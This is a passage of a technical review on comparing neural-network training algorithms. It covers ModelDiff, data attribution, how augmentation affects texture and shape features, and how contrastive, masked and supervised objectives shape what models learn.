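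A sum of separate contributions can predict the outcome, even though training a network is far from linear. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with subsets they had not used to fit the regression. They trained 100 networks on each subset and averaged their margins. The datamodels' predictions matched these averages almost perfectly.

Datamodels also avoid the problem of matching neurons, because they assign weights to the same training examples for both algorithms. Researchers can therefore subtract one algorithm's datamodel from another's, and can even compare a neural network with a decision tree, which has no neurons.

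### From datamodels to a suspected feature

ModelDiff starts with one datamodel per test picture for each algorithm and divides each by its length, so that only the relative weights of the training examples matter. It then subtracts from algorithm 1's datamodel its projection onto algorithm 2's datamodel for the same picture. Because both vectors now have length 1, the residual is

θ<sup>(1\2)</sup> = θ<sup>(1)</sup> − (θ<sup>(1)</sup> · θ<sup>(2)</sup>) θ<sup>(2)</sup>.

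In a toy example, the training set has three pictures: a spider in close-up, a spider on a web and a spider on a leaf. For some test picture, algorithm 1 has the datamodel (0.8, 0.6, 0) and algorithm 2 has (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both rely mainly on the close-up, but algorithm 1 also uses the web picture and algorithm 2 the leaf picture. The dot product of the two datamodels is 0.64, so the projection of algorithm 1's datamodel onto algorithm 2's is 0.64 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (0.512, 0, 0.384), and the residual is (0.288, 0.6, −0.384).

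The web picture has the largest weight in the residual, as it should. But the close-up still has a weight of 0.288 although both algorithms rely on it equally, and the leaf picture has a weight of −0.384 although algorithm 1 ignores it. The residual is what remains after removing the best-fitting multiple of algorithm 2's whole pattern, so it isn't a list of examples that only algorithm 1 uses.

The next step applies principal component analysis to the residuals of all the test pictures, which finds the directions along which they vary most. Each direction *u* is a weighted combination of training examples. To check that *u* really separates the algorithms, Shah and colleagues compute

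Δ(*u*) = ‖Θ<sup>(1)</sup>*u*‖² − ‖Θ<sup>(2)</sup>*u*‖²,

where each matrix Θ holds one algorithm's datamodels, one row per test picture. With only the one test picture above, *u* is the residual scaled to length 1, and the gap is 0.59 − 0 = 0.59. With thousands of pictures the second term is rarely zero, because a direction that many residuals share need not be perpendicular to all of algorithm 2's datamodels.

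Suppose the probability of including each training example *i* changes from 1/2 to (1 + *u*<sub>*i*</sub>)/2. If the datamodels predict perfectly, the gap Δ(*u*) is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in algorithm 1's outputs over the test pictures, minus the same sum for algorithm 2.

A person then looks at the test pictures whose residuals align best with *u* and compares them with random pictures of the same class. It also helps to look at the training pictures that influence this group much more under one algorithm than under the other. Once the person has a guess, such as "spider webs", they add that feature to all test pictures and measure how the confidence in the class changes. Shah and colleagues averaged this change over 500 models per algorithm.

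### Three comparisons of image classifiers

They applied the method to data augmentation, pretraining and the settings of SGD. The table gives the average change in confidence, in percentage points, with the strength of each added feature.

| Comparison | Feature added | Class | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Spider web, 30% opacity | Spider | +11 with augmentation, +1 without |
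| Augmentation | Yellow polka dots, 30% opacity | Salamander | +14 with augmentation, +2 without |
| Pretraining | Yellow square, 40 pixels | Landbird | +12 from scratch, a decrease with pretraining |
| Pretraining | Human face, various sizes | Landbird | Up to +4 with pretraining, no significant change from scratch |
| SGD noise | Black-and-white patch, 6 pixels | Dog | +14 with low noise, +9 with high noise |
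| SGD noise | Two rectangles, 8 pixels | Truck | +7 with low noise, +2 with high noise |

In all six cases, a stronger change widened the gap between the algorithms, so the size of an effect means little without knowing how strong the change was. Shah and colleagues give increases of 11, 13 and 15 points for spider webs in different places.

For the augmentation study, Shah and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on Living17, a set of 88,400 training photographs of 17 kinds of organism, with and without random cropping and horizontal flips. Images along one direction showed spiders on webs, and images along another showed salamanders with yellow dots. Training pictures with web-like patterns strongly influenced the predictions for the spiders only when the models had trained with augmentation. Lowering the minimum crop from the whole picture to 8% of its area made the models more sensitive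 to both webs and yellow dots, which suggests that cropping contributes to the effect.

To study pretraining, the researchers used Waterbirds, a dataset in which birds from one set of photographs appear on land or water backgrounds from another. In the training data, the background usually matches the type of bird, so it works as a spurious feature. ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on these 4,795 pictures treated yellow as a sign of a landbird. Pretraining on ImageNet removed this spurious feature but introduced another, because the pretrained networks treated human faces in the background as a sign of a landbird. The researchers cut the test faces from ImageNet's validation photographs, so faces from another source would have been a cleaner test.

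The third study compared high and low noise in SGD. Each update uses only a small random batch of examples, so it deviates from the update that the whole dataset would give. Larger steps and smaller batches make training noisier. On CIFAR-10, the high-noise algorithm started with a learning rate of 0.1, lowered it over time, and used batches of 256 pictures. The low-noise algorithm kept the rate at 0.02 and used batches of 1,024. Low noise made the models rely more on simple patterns. For dogs, though, the difference was only one of degree, since the black-and-white patch raised confidence by 9 points even in the high-noise models.

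The same datamodels can be used to score the overall similarity of two algorithms by averaging, over the test pictures, the cosine of the angle between their datamodels (0.64 in the three-picture example). By this measure, the training choice mattered more than the size of the network in two comparisons. Pretrained ResNet-50 networks were more like pretrained ResNet-18 networks than like ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch, and on CIFAR-10, high-noise networks were more like narrower high-noise networks than like low-noise networks of the same width. Unlike CKA, which compares activations, this score measures how much two algorithms depend on the same training data.

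### How well the case studies isolate the algorithm

ModelDiff handles seed variance well, because both the datamodels and the final tests average over many training runs. The final tests also intervene directly on the input. The weakness is that the compared models were not equally accurate. On Living17, the models reached 89.2% accuracy with augmentation and 81.9% without. On CIFAR-10, they reached 93.3% with high noise and 89.5% with low noise. On Waterbirds, a two-class task, they reached 89.1% with pretraining but only 63.6% from scratch.

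A classifier that has learned less about spiders may respond less to anything associated with them, including webs, so the weak response to webs without augmentation is not clear evidence that augmentation favours webs in particular. But a general difference in model quality can't easily explain all the results. On Waterbirds, the weaker models responded more to yellow and less to faces, and on CIFAR-10 the weaker models responded more to both added patterns.

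Shah and colleagues ran a control that bears on this problem. They repeated the analysis using only test pictures on which the two algorithms' models usually agreed, and compared the new directions with the original ones. The cosine similarity was at least 0.998 for both augmentation features and both SGD features, 0.977 for yellow and 0.740 for faces. So the directions do more than pick out pictures that one algorithm gets wrong, and the method can find differences that comparing predicted labels would miss. The control is weaker evidence on accuracy, because the models still differ in overall accuracy even though they usually agree on the selected pictures.

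Another problem with the pretraining study is that the two algorithms received different data. The pretrained networks learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection, as well as from Waterbirds. The study therefore shows the effect of pretraining on ImageNet, but not how much of that effect comes from having a pretraining stage and how much comes from the photographs used in it.

A person also has to guess the feature. A wrong guess will often fail the final test because it doesn't change the predictions, but the test can't rule out a related feature. For example, the patch for black-and-white texture loosely resembled a dog's nose, so the models may have responded to that resemblance rather than the texture. In the augmentation study, spider webs came from the second direction and polka dots from the fifth, so the published features are examples of differences between the algorithms, not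 a complete list.

Shah and colleagues showed that CLIP can help people guess which feature a direction represents. They used it to compare the pictures from each Waterbirds direction with about 20,000 common English words, and kept the words that matched those pictures better than they matched the dataset as a whole. The words included "yellow", "lemon" and "sulphur" for one direction, and "florist", "faces" and "counselors" for the other, so a person still had to decide which words named the feature.

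The tests measured the models' confidence, and raising the confidence in "spider" by 11 points may leave most predicted labels unchanged. The results therefore identify features that the models use, but they don't establish how often those features cause errors.

### Cheaper ways to trace predictions to data

ModelDiff requires training many networks. For each of the two algorithms in a comparison, Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 networks on Living17, 50,000 on Waterbirds and 50,000 on CIFAR-10, for a total of 440,000. They found that 5,000 networks per algorithm would have given similar datamodels on Waterbirds, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. Training even 5,000 networks is impractical for large models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) says that training so many models takes too much compute beyond simple tasks. It also reports that training data influence small and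 large models in consistent ways, so small models might stand in for large ones.

Other researchers try to avoid retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example *i* a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> that multiplies its contribution to the loss. In ordinary training all the weights are 1, and removing an example sets its weight to 0. MAGIC works backwards through every step of a training run to compute how a test output *f* responds to a tiny change in each weight. It then predicts the effect of removing a set *S* of examples by adding up these responses:

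*f*(without *S*) − *f*(with all examples) ≈ −Σ<sub>*i*∈*S*</sub> ∂*f*/∂*w*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The usual measure of success is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove many random sets of training examples, retrain each time, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions. MAGIC scored 0.97 there, and earlier methods did no better than chance.

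Despite this accuracy, using MAGIC for ModelDiff still takes a lot of computation. MAGIC needs a separate calculation for every test example, and each takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, that equals 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. The datamodels took 50,000 runs on half the data. MAGIC also explains only one run with a fixed seed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that describing an algorithm requires averaging over seeds, which multiplies the computation again. MAGIC therefore saves work mainly when researchers study only a few test examples.

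*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of calculations. One backward pass can measure the influence of the training data on a weighted mixture of test examples, so passes on a few well-chosen mixtures can replace many separate ones. The paper's algorithm, SPELL, chooses the mixtures so that every test example counts equally. This suits ModelDiff, which also gives every datamodel the same length. With 100 passes for 500 test pictures from CIFAR-10, SPELL scored 0.45, about half of the 0.91 scored with all 500 passes. On a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, it scored 0.55 with a fifth of the passes, compared with 0.995 for all of them.

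*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains an encoder to turn texts into vectors that predict which sets of training examples will help most on a test example. Attribution then requires no gradients. The encoder learns from the results of actual training, so comparing two algorithms would probably require a separate encoder for each.

Approximate methods can mislead such comparisons because their errors can depend on the algorithm. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow the training run step by step. For models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, a formula built for AdamW was much more accurate than one built for SGD. Accuracy was also higher at lower learning rates. Researchers who use one formula to compare two optimizers or two learning rates could therefore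 mistake a difference in the formula's accuracy for a difference in which training examples the models rely on.

### Language models

ModelDiff's three case studies all concern image classifiers, and no published work seems to use the full method to compare language-model training algorithms. LessWrong's page on *model diffing*, the comparison of related models, mentions the paper only as an example of a similar technique. Studies of language models have mostly compared internal features instead.

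Attribution methods can also be unreliable. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested them on language models fine-tuned on invented facts, so that only known documents could be the source of each fact. The methods got worse when more documents repeated the same fact, and when other documents used wording similar to the question's. Repetition is a serious problem for studying features, because a network usually learns a general feature from many examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods built on the same principle were partly interchangeable, while those built on different principles agreed only partially. Two researchers comparing the same pair of algorithms could therefore single out different training examples if they used different attribution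 methods.

The most direct evidence comes from *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026). They trained language models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic in four formats, such as worked examples and bare facts like "88 * 2 = 176". Then they used MAGIC to score each block of 512 tokens (pieces of text) by its effect on a kind of two-step problem absent from the training data. Over a full run of the smaller model, the calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores unusable. A version that prevented the overflow scored only 0.17 to 0.22 when checked against actual retraining. Attribution worked over stretches of 100 training steps, scoring 0.86 to 0.99 for the larger model.

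Lee and colleagues found that even accurate scores for one run barely predicted the scores for another. When they changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the correlation between the runs' rankings of the same blocks was between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing only the seed disturbed the rankings about as much as changing the optimizer, so a single run with each optimizer can't show that the two rely on different data. Averaging over runs would help if the true correlation between seeds were 0.09, because two averages of 40 runs each would then have a correlation of about 0.8, but it wouldn't help if the true correlation were zero.

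Patterns for whole formats were more stable. Worked examples and bare facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%. This held across seeds, batch sizes and optimizers. When Lee and colleagues removed the worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks. Part of that effect may be due to the worked examples having the same format as the test.

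A version of ModelDiff for language models might therefore use one coordinate per family of training data instead of one per example. The results would be more repeatable and require much less computation. But researchers would have to choose the families in advance, and they would miss any feature spread across several families. For example, they would miss spider webs if the only families were the 17 classes of Living17.

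## What data augmentation does to learned features

Shah and colleagues found that classifiers trained with random crops and flips relied more on spider webs to identify spiders than classifiers trained without these augmentations. A likely reason is that a crop may contain only the web but keep the label "spider". Augmentation usually changes the input but not the label, so features that the change often destroys predict the label less reliably, which makes the surviving features relatively more useful.

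The standard ImageNet recipe cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarges it to full size. In a photograph of a cat, many crops show only a flank or part of the head, so they lose the outline but keep the fur. Random crops should therefore make networks rely more on texture. Colour distortion randomly shifts or removes the colours, so a ginger cat may come out green or grey. Colour is then a poor predictor of the class, but the outline and the pattern of the fur are still useful.

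### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the images usually used to test texture against shape, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed these images to people and to networks. Shape bias, the share of "shape" answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture, was 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50.

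Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the object's shape but replaces its texture. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones gave an accuracy of 76.7%.

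Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect of more ordinary augmentations. Random crops lowered shape bias in all four architectures they tried, by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with crops from the centre. They then added other augmentations one at a time to a ResNet-50 already trained with random crops, altering about half of the images:

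| Added augmentation | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Rotation by 90°, 180° or 270° | 19.4% | 75.7% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of the image) | 21.4% | 76.9% |
| Sobel filtering (emphasizing edges) | 24.8% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 75.6% |

The augmentations had a cumulative effect on shape bias, which reached 48.7% when colour distortion, blur, noise and a minimum crop of 64% were combined. Stronger augmentation with longer training raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 71.1%, but accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

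Colour distortion is the cleanest comparison, because it hardly changed ordinary accuracy. The ResNet-50s trained with random and central crops differed by almost six points in accuracy, which could explain part of their difference in shape bias. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can also rise when the network classifies fewer images by texture. Noise raised the share of images classified by shape from 11.7% to 17.2%, but part of the rise in shape bias came from a drop in the share classified by texture, from 48.4% to 38.8%.

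Hermann and colleagues could still decode shape from the last convolutional layer of a texture-biased AlexNet for 77.9% of images with conflicting shape and texture, but texture for only 65.6%.

### Newer tests of the texture claim

Recent studies question whether the conflicting images measure reliance on texture at all. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture fills both the object and the background, and brings colours and small contours with it. The borrowed colours may also explain part of the effect of colour distortion, since a network that ignores colour loses some of the evidence for the "texture" answer.

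Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 trained with basic augmentation kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a coarse grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall outline. It kept only 28% with a finer grid, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. The network therefore depended mostly on local shape. The random-crop explanation fits this result at least as well as it fits a texture bias, because a crop that loses the outline can still contain a whole ear.

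With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy under the finer shuffle. People kept 76%, and so did a CLIP model. The recipe combines stronger augmentation with more regularization and longer training, so we can't attribute the gain to augmentation alone. Burgert and colleagues also warn that shuffled tiles resemble some training augmentations, such as Cutout, which may have prepared networks for the test. CLIP was also trained on different data. All the models compared here have fewer than 90 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about much larger vision models.

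Two other studies found problems with the original images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background of the test images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people agreed poorly about which texture the original images showed, with agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for a redesigned set.

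*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that images with conflicting shape and texture show which cue a network follows, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on either. Hermann and colleagues used the same test images for every augmentation, so their comparisons are still good evidence that augmentation changes which cue a network follows on these images. They are much weaker evidence that standard networks mainly use texture to recognise ordinary photographs.

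### Making a feature harder to learn

Augmentation can also affect a feature that stays perfectly reliable. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* that augmentation changes how easily a network learns each feature, and they prove this for a simple two-layer network.

In their model, each training example contains one genuine feature, which determines the label, and a patch of random noise found in no other example. For instance, some pictures of cows show the cow facing right and a few show it facing left. The network can fit an example by learning its feature or by memorizing its noise. All the examples with the same feature push the weights in the same direction, while each patch of noise pushes alone. If feature *k* appears in a fraction ρ<sub>*k*</sub> of *n* examples, the network learns the feature before it memorizes the noise when, roughly,

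*n*ρ<sub>*k*</sub> > σ<sup>*q*</sup>,

where σ is the strength of the noise relative to the feature, and *q* ≥ 3 is an exponent in the network's activation function.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, with σ = 4 and *q* = 3, so the threshold is 64. One feature appears in 910 examples and nine others appear in 10 each. The network learns the common feature and memorizes the other 90 examples, so it can only guess when a new example contains a rare feature. If an augmentation turns every feature into each of the others, as a mirror image turns a right-facing cow into a left-facing one, the dataset grows to 10,000 examples, 1,000 for each feature, and the network learns all ten. These numbers only illustrate the condition, because the theorems concern very large dimensions. The proof also assumes that the augmentation balances the features exactly, which real augmentations rarely do.

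Shen and colleagues tested how augmentation affects the learning of a spurious feature, using photographs of cats and dogs. They added a row of random pixels to some training images, always in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. In one version of the training, they moved the row up or down by at most two pixels in each pass through the data and left the rest of the image unchanged. The cat and dog rows were far enough apart that the row's position still identified the class. Moving the row nevertheless improved accuracy on test images without one. The augmentation made the spurious feature harder to learn but no less predictive, and it added no new information about cats or dogs.

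### Better on average, worse for some classes

The same crop can remove the evidence for one class and keep it for another. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying the minimum crop size from 100% of the picture down to 8%, with 20 runs per setting. Smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Random crops also lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

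They attribute this to whether an augmentation preserves the label. If a crop no longer shows what its label says, a network that fits the crop perfectly has learned something false. When they tested trained networks on crops, the networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, but had more trouble with others once about half was gone. The harm can also carry over to a new task. Random crops during ImageNet pretraining lowered accuracy on one class of iNaturalist, a dataset of species, from 70% to 30%, although they trained only a linear classifier on the new data.

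However, much of the measured harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the analysis with labels that allow several correct answers per picture. The number of classes that lost more than four points of accuracy under the strongest crops fell from 83 with the original labels to 37 with the new ones. With the new labels, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest under the strongest crops.

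The remaining harm comes from the network confusing one class with another. A close crop of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. The affected classes show a pattern only when each is compared with the class the network confuses it with. This may be why *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), which found that random crops hurt about 12% of ImageNet classes, found no pattern in the names of those classes. Kirichenko and colleagues attributed 53% of the confusions to similar objects, such as frying pans and woks, and 21% to objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards. Another 16% involved classes with practically the same meaning, and 10% involved unrelated classes, such as bath towels and pillows.

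An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this account. Balestriero and colleagues had tried to protect the harmed classes by not cropping their training pictures, but this lowered accuracy on those classes to 43.0%. If crops of cars cause the errors on wheels, the cropping of cars has to change instead. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the crops for the 50 classes that networks had increasingly predicted by mistake. Average accuracy on the 50 most harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

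### Contrastive learning

In supervised training, the labels still reward a network for recognising the object, whatever the augmentation does. Contrastive learning on images has no labels, so augmentation defines the task. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two altered views of each picture and trains the network to pick out the matching view from a batch of others. For matching views *i* and *j* with representations *z*<sub>*i*</sub> and *z*<sub>*j*</sub>, the loss is

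−log [ exp(sim(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>*j*</sub>)/τ) / Σ<sub>*k*≠*i*</sub> exp(sim(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>*k*</sub>)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant. Any feature will do if the two views share it and other pictures lack it. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little about the objects. Colour distortion blocks this solution, and without it SimCLR learns much worse representations. (Masked training, which has a network fill in hidden parts of an image, doesn't need matching views.)

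In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied what happens when the augmentation leaves such an easy feature in place. In one experiment, they attached a random number to each picture as extra image channels and gave both views the same number. With 16 random bits there are 65,536 possible numbers, so almost every picture in a batch of 512 has a unique number, and the network can match the two views from the number alone. The number would be of little use to a supervised network, because it is unrelated to the label. They found that a few bits of an easy shared feature could suppress other features, or even prevent the network from learning them. Large objects also suppressed smaller ones in the same picture.

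Suppression is hard to remove by changing the training. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that an easy irrelevant feature can suppress the features that identify the class when the representation has too few dimensions, and reports that adding dimensions reduces the problem. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows that a lower contrastive loss doesn't generally prevent suppression, and that adjusting the task to improve one feature often makes another worse. The problem may extend to CLIP, since *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links it to cases where CLIP represents pictures with different meanings very similarly.

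Differences between contrastive and supervised networks can come from augmentation rather than the objective. In tests by Hermann and colleagues, SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary supervised ResNet-50. But a supervised network with SimCLR's augmentation and training schedule had 40.4%, so the contrastive objective doesn't explain SimCLR's higher shape bias.

### Which failures are predictable

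Predictions about an augmentation's effects are most reliable for the cues it removes. Networks trained with strong crops should confuse an object with things that often fill a crop of it, such as a car with a wheel. Colour distortion should make networks confuse classes that differ mainly in colour, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that colour changes often did affect such pairs. In contrastive learning, a network may fail to learn small objects or fine distinctions if the augmentation leaves other cues that make the views easier to match.

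It is harder to predict which remaining cue a network will use instead. Stylized training made networks more robust to almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, but less robust to blur. They suggest that the paintings used as style images added too much fine detail, a side effect that has little to do with shape. The cue also depends on the data. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture with the same crops and flips on different kinds of image, networks for everyday photographs relied most on local shape, those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Colour distortion that does little harm on ImageNet could therefore remove much of the evidence a medical classifier needs.

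Balestriero and colleagues found that changing weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small but leaves the images untouched, also raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, including how often each model wrongly predicts each class. If stronger augmentation made a model mistake wheels for cars, the comparison would show lower accuracy on "wheel" and more false predictions of "car".

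## What the pretraining objective does to learned features

SimCLR's higher shape bias came from its augmentation, so a contrastive network can differ from a supervised one for reasons unrelated to the objective. But the objective determines what a network has to predict, and therefore which information about the input it needs.

### What each loss rewards

In supervised classification, the loss for a picture *x* with label *y* is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. A feature helps lower this loss only if it separates one class from another. To tell zebras from horses, a network can use the stripes, but it gains nothing from representing the direction the zebra faces or the grass around it.

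The contrastive loss, given above for SimCLR, falls as the representations of two views of the same picture become more alike and rises as they become more like those of other pictures. Each view has a single representation, so the most useful features are those that identify the picture as a whole.

Masked reconstruction cuts a picture into patches, hides some of them and trains the network to fill them in. Let *X*<sub>*p*</sub> be the content of patch *p*, *M* the set of hidden patches, and *F*(*X̃*) the network's reconstruction from the picture with those patches blanked out. The loss is

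Σ<sub>*p*∈*M*</sub> ‖*X*<sub>*p*</sub> − *F*(*X̃*)<sub>*p*</sub>‖²,

the squared error summed over the hidden patches. Every hidden patch counts separately, so the network has to predict the grass as well as the zebra.

### Whole objects and local detail

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares two Vision Transformers of the same size, both pretrained on ImageNet without labels. One learned with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, and the other with SimMIM, a masked method. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information each image patch takes from the others.

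The researchers first measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. This was much larger in the contrastive network, especially in the later layers. They then measured how much a patch's attention depends on its own position, using the normalized mutual information

*I*(*q*, *k*) / √(*H*(*q*) *H*(*k*)),

where *q* is the position of the patch, *k* is the position it attends to, *I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy. The score is zero if every patch attends to the same places. In the later layers it was much lower for the contrastive network, where patches from different parts of a picture all attended to the outline of the main object. The contrastive network therefore separated pictures from one another well but made the patches within a picture more alike. The masked network kept the patches distinct.

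Park and colleagues also split the representations into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across a picture, such as its overall layout, and high frequencies to fine texture and narrow edges. The contrastive network's representations contained much less high-frequency information.

The two networks also differed in which layers mattered most. A linear classifier trained on the early layers was more accurate for the masked network, while one trained on the later layers was more accurate for the contrastive network. To test this more directly, the researchers reset a few layers to untrained weights before fine-tuning. Resetting early layers hurt the masked network more, and resetting later layers generally hurt the contrastive network more, though they ran this test only once.

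Because the two objectives favour different information, Park and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of both losses. With a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive loss, accuracy on iNaturalist's species photographs was 68.8%, compared with 66.2% for contrastive training alone and 62.1% for masked training alone.

Both networks learned from the same photographs, but possibly with different augmentation, because most of the analyses used published models trained with their own recipes. This possible difference matters most for the results on pictures with altered textures, where the contrastive network relied more on shape than a supervised network did, and the masked network relied more on texture. Augmentation could explain those results, as it did for SimCLR. The attention results are harder to explain by augmentation, since they follow from what each loss requires. They also held for two more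 methods of each kind.

### Why contrastive training can ignore small features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this difference arises in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It analyzes pictures that each have one large area, such as a dog, and several small ones, such as leaves or a fence. All patches in an area share a feature that no other area has.

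In masked training, only the visible leaf patches show what a hidden leaf patch contains, so attending to the dog produces an error. Huang and colleagues prove that each hidden patch ends up attending almost entirely to the visible patches of its own area. When the large area dominates strongly, a patch in a small area first learns to ignore the dog and then learns to attend to the leaves.

In contrastive training, the network averages the information that all the patches have gathered through attention. Suppose a dog fills half the picture and ten small areas fill 5% each. If every patch attends to its own area, the dot product between the representations of two views is about 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275. If every patch attends to the dog, the dot product is 1, so the views are easier to match. It would work equally well if every patch attended to one of the small areas, but the dog receives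 the most attention at the start of training because it has the most patches. Huang and colleagues prove that all patches end up attending to the large area, even when it dominates only slightly.

The proof uses the plain dot product. With cosine similarity, which SimCLR uses, both solutions in this example would score 1, and the advantage of attending only to the dog would disappear. The theory therefore shows how contrastive training can lose small features, but not that every contrastive method must lose them.

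Huang and colleagues also measured attention in the last layer of four full-sized networks. Attention varied more from patch to patch in the masked network than in either the contrastive or the supervised network, so masked training is the unusual objective by this measure.

### Do different objectives produce different errors?

Networks can represent pictures differently and still make the same mistakes. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared the errors of 82 models. They define error inconsistency as the share of test pictures that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. To match the models on performance, they limited most comparisons to those with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet. They paired each model with a reference ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy, and also measured the accuracy of the two models' combined predictions.

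| Main difference from the reference | Second model | Its accuracy | Error inconsistency | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 0.085 | 77.3% |
| Objective | SimCLR | 75.6% | 0.128 | 78.4% |
| Architecture | ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 0.147 | 78.9% |
| Objective and data | CLIP-S | 75.7% | 0.169 | 80.4% |
| Objective and data | ALIGN | 75.5% | 0.230 | 83.4% |

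ALIGN, like CLIP, learned from pictures with captions. Together, ALIGN and the ResNet-50 were about seven points more accurate than either alone. At least one of them was right on about 87.5% of the pictures, so the combination kept most of the correct answers that the two models gave between them. Their errors were far from independent, since independent errors would give an inconsistency of about 0.37. This overlap fits the hypothesis that capable networks converge, but it could also mean that some pictures are hard for any model.

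The largest differences can't be attributed to the objective, because ALIGN and CLIP were also trained on different data from the models they were compared with. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CLIP was better at recognising human-made objects and the ResNet-50 at recognising things in nature. They saw a similar division between CLIP and SimCLR, although both are contrastive, and suspect that CLIP's training data caused much of it. The Waterbirds pretraining study has the same problem. ALIGN also classified the pictures without training on ImageNet labels. With a classifier trained on those labels, its error inconsistency fell to 0.168, though its accuracy also rose to 84.7%.

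Only two of the 82 models were meant to change the objective while keeping the data fixed. One was SimCLR, and the other was a small Vision Transformer trained to imitate another network. The small Vision Transformer had an inconsistency of 0.125, but it also had a different architecture. SimCLR's errors differed from the reference model's more than a retrained ResNet-50's did, but less than the supervised Vision Transformer's did. This is modest evidence that the objective affects which pictures a network gets wrong, but it is not evidence that the objective matters more than the architecture.

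### Objectives for language models

Language models learn by predicting tokens, and their objectives differ in which tokens they hide. Causal training predicts each token *x*<sub>*t*</sub> from the tokens before it, with the loss

−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

Masked training, used for BERT, hides some of the tokens and predicts them from the visible ones on both sides:

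−Σ<sub>*i* hidden</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | visible tokens).

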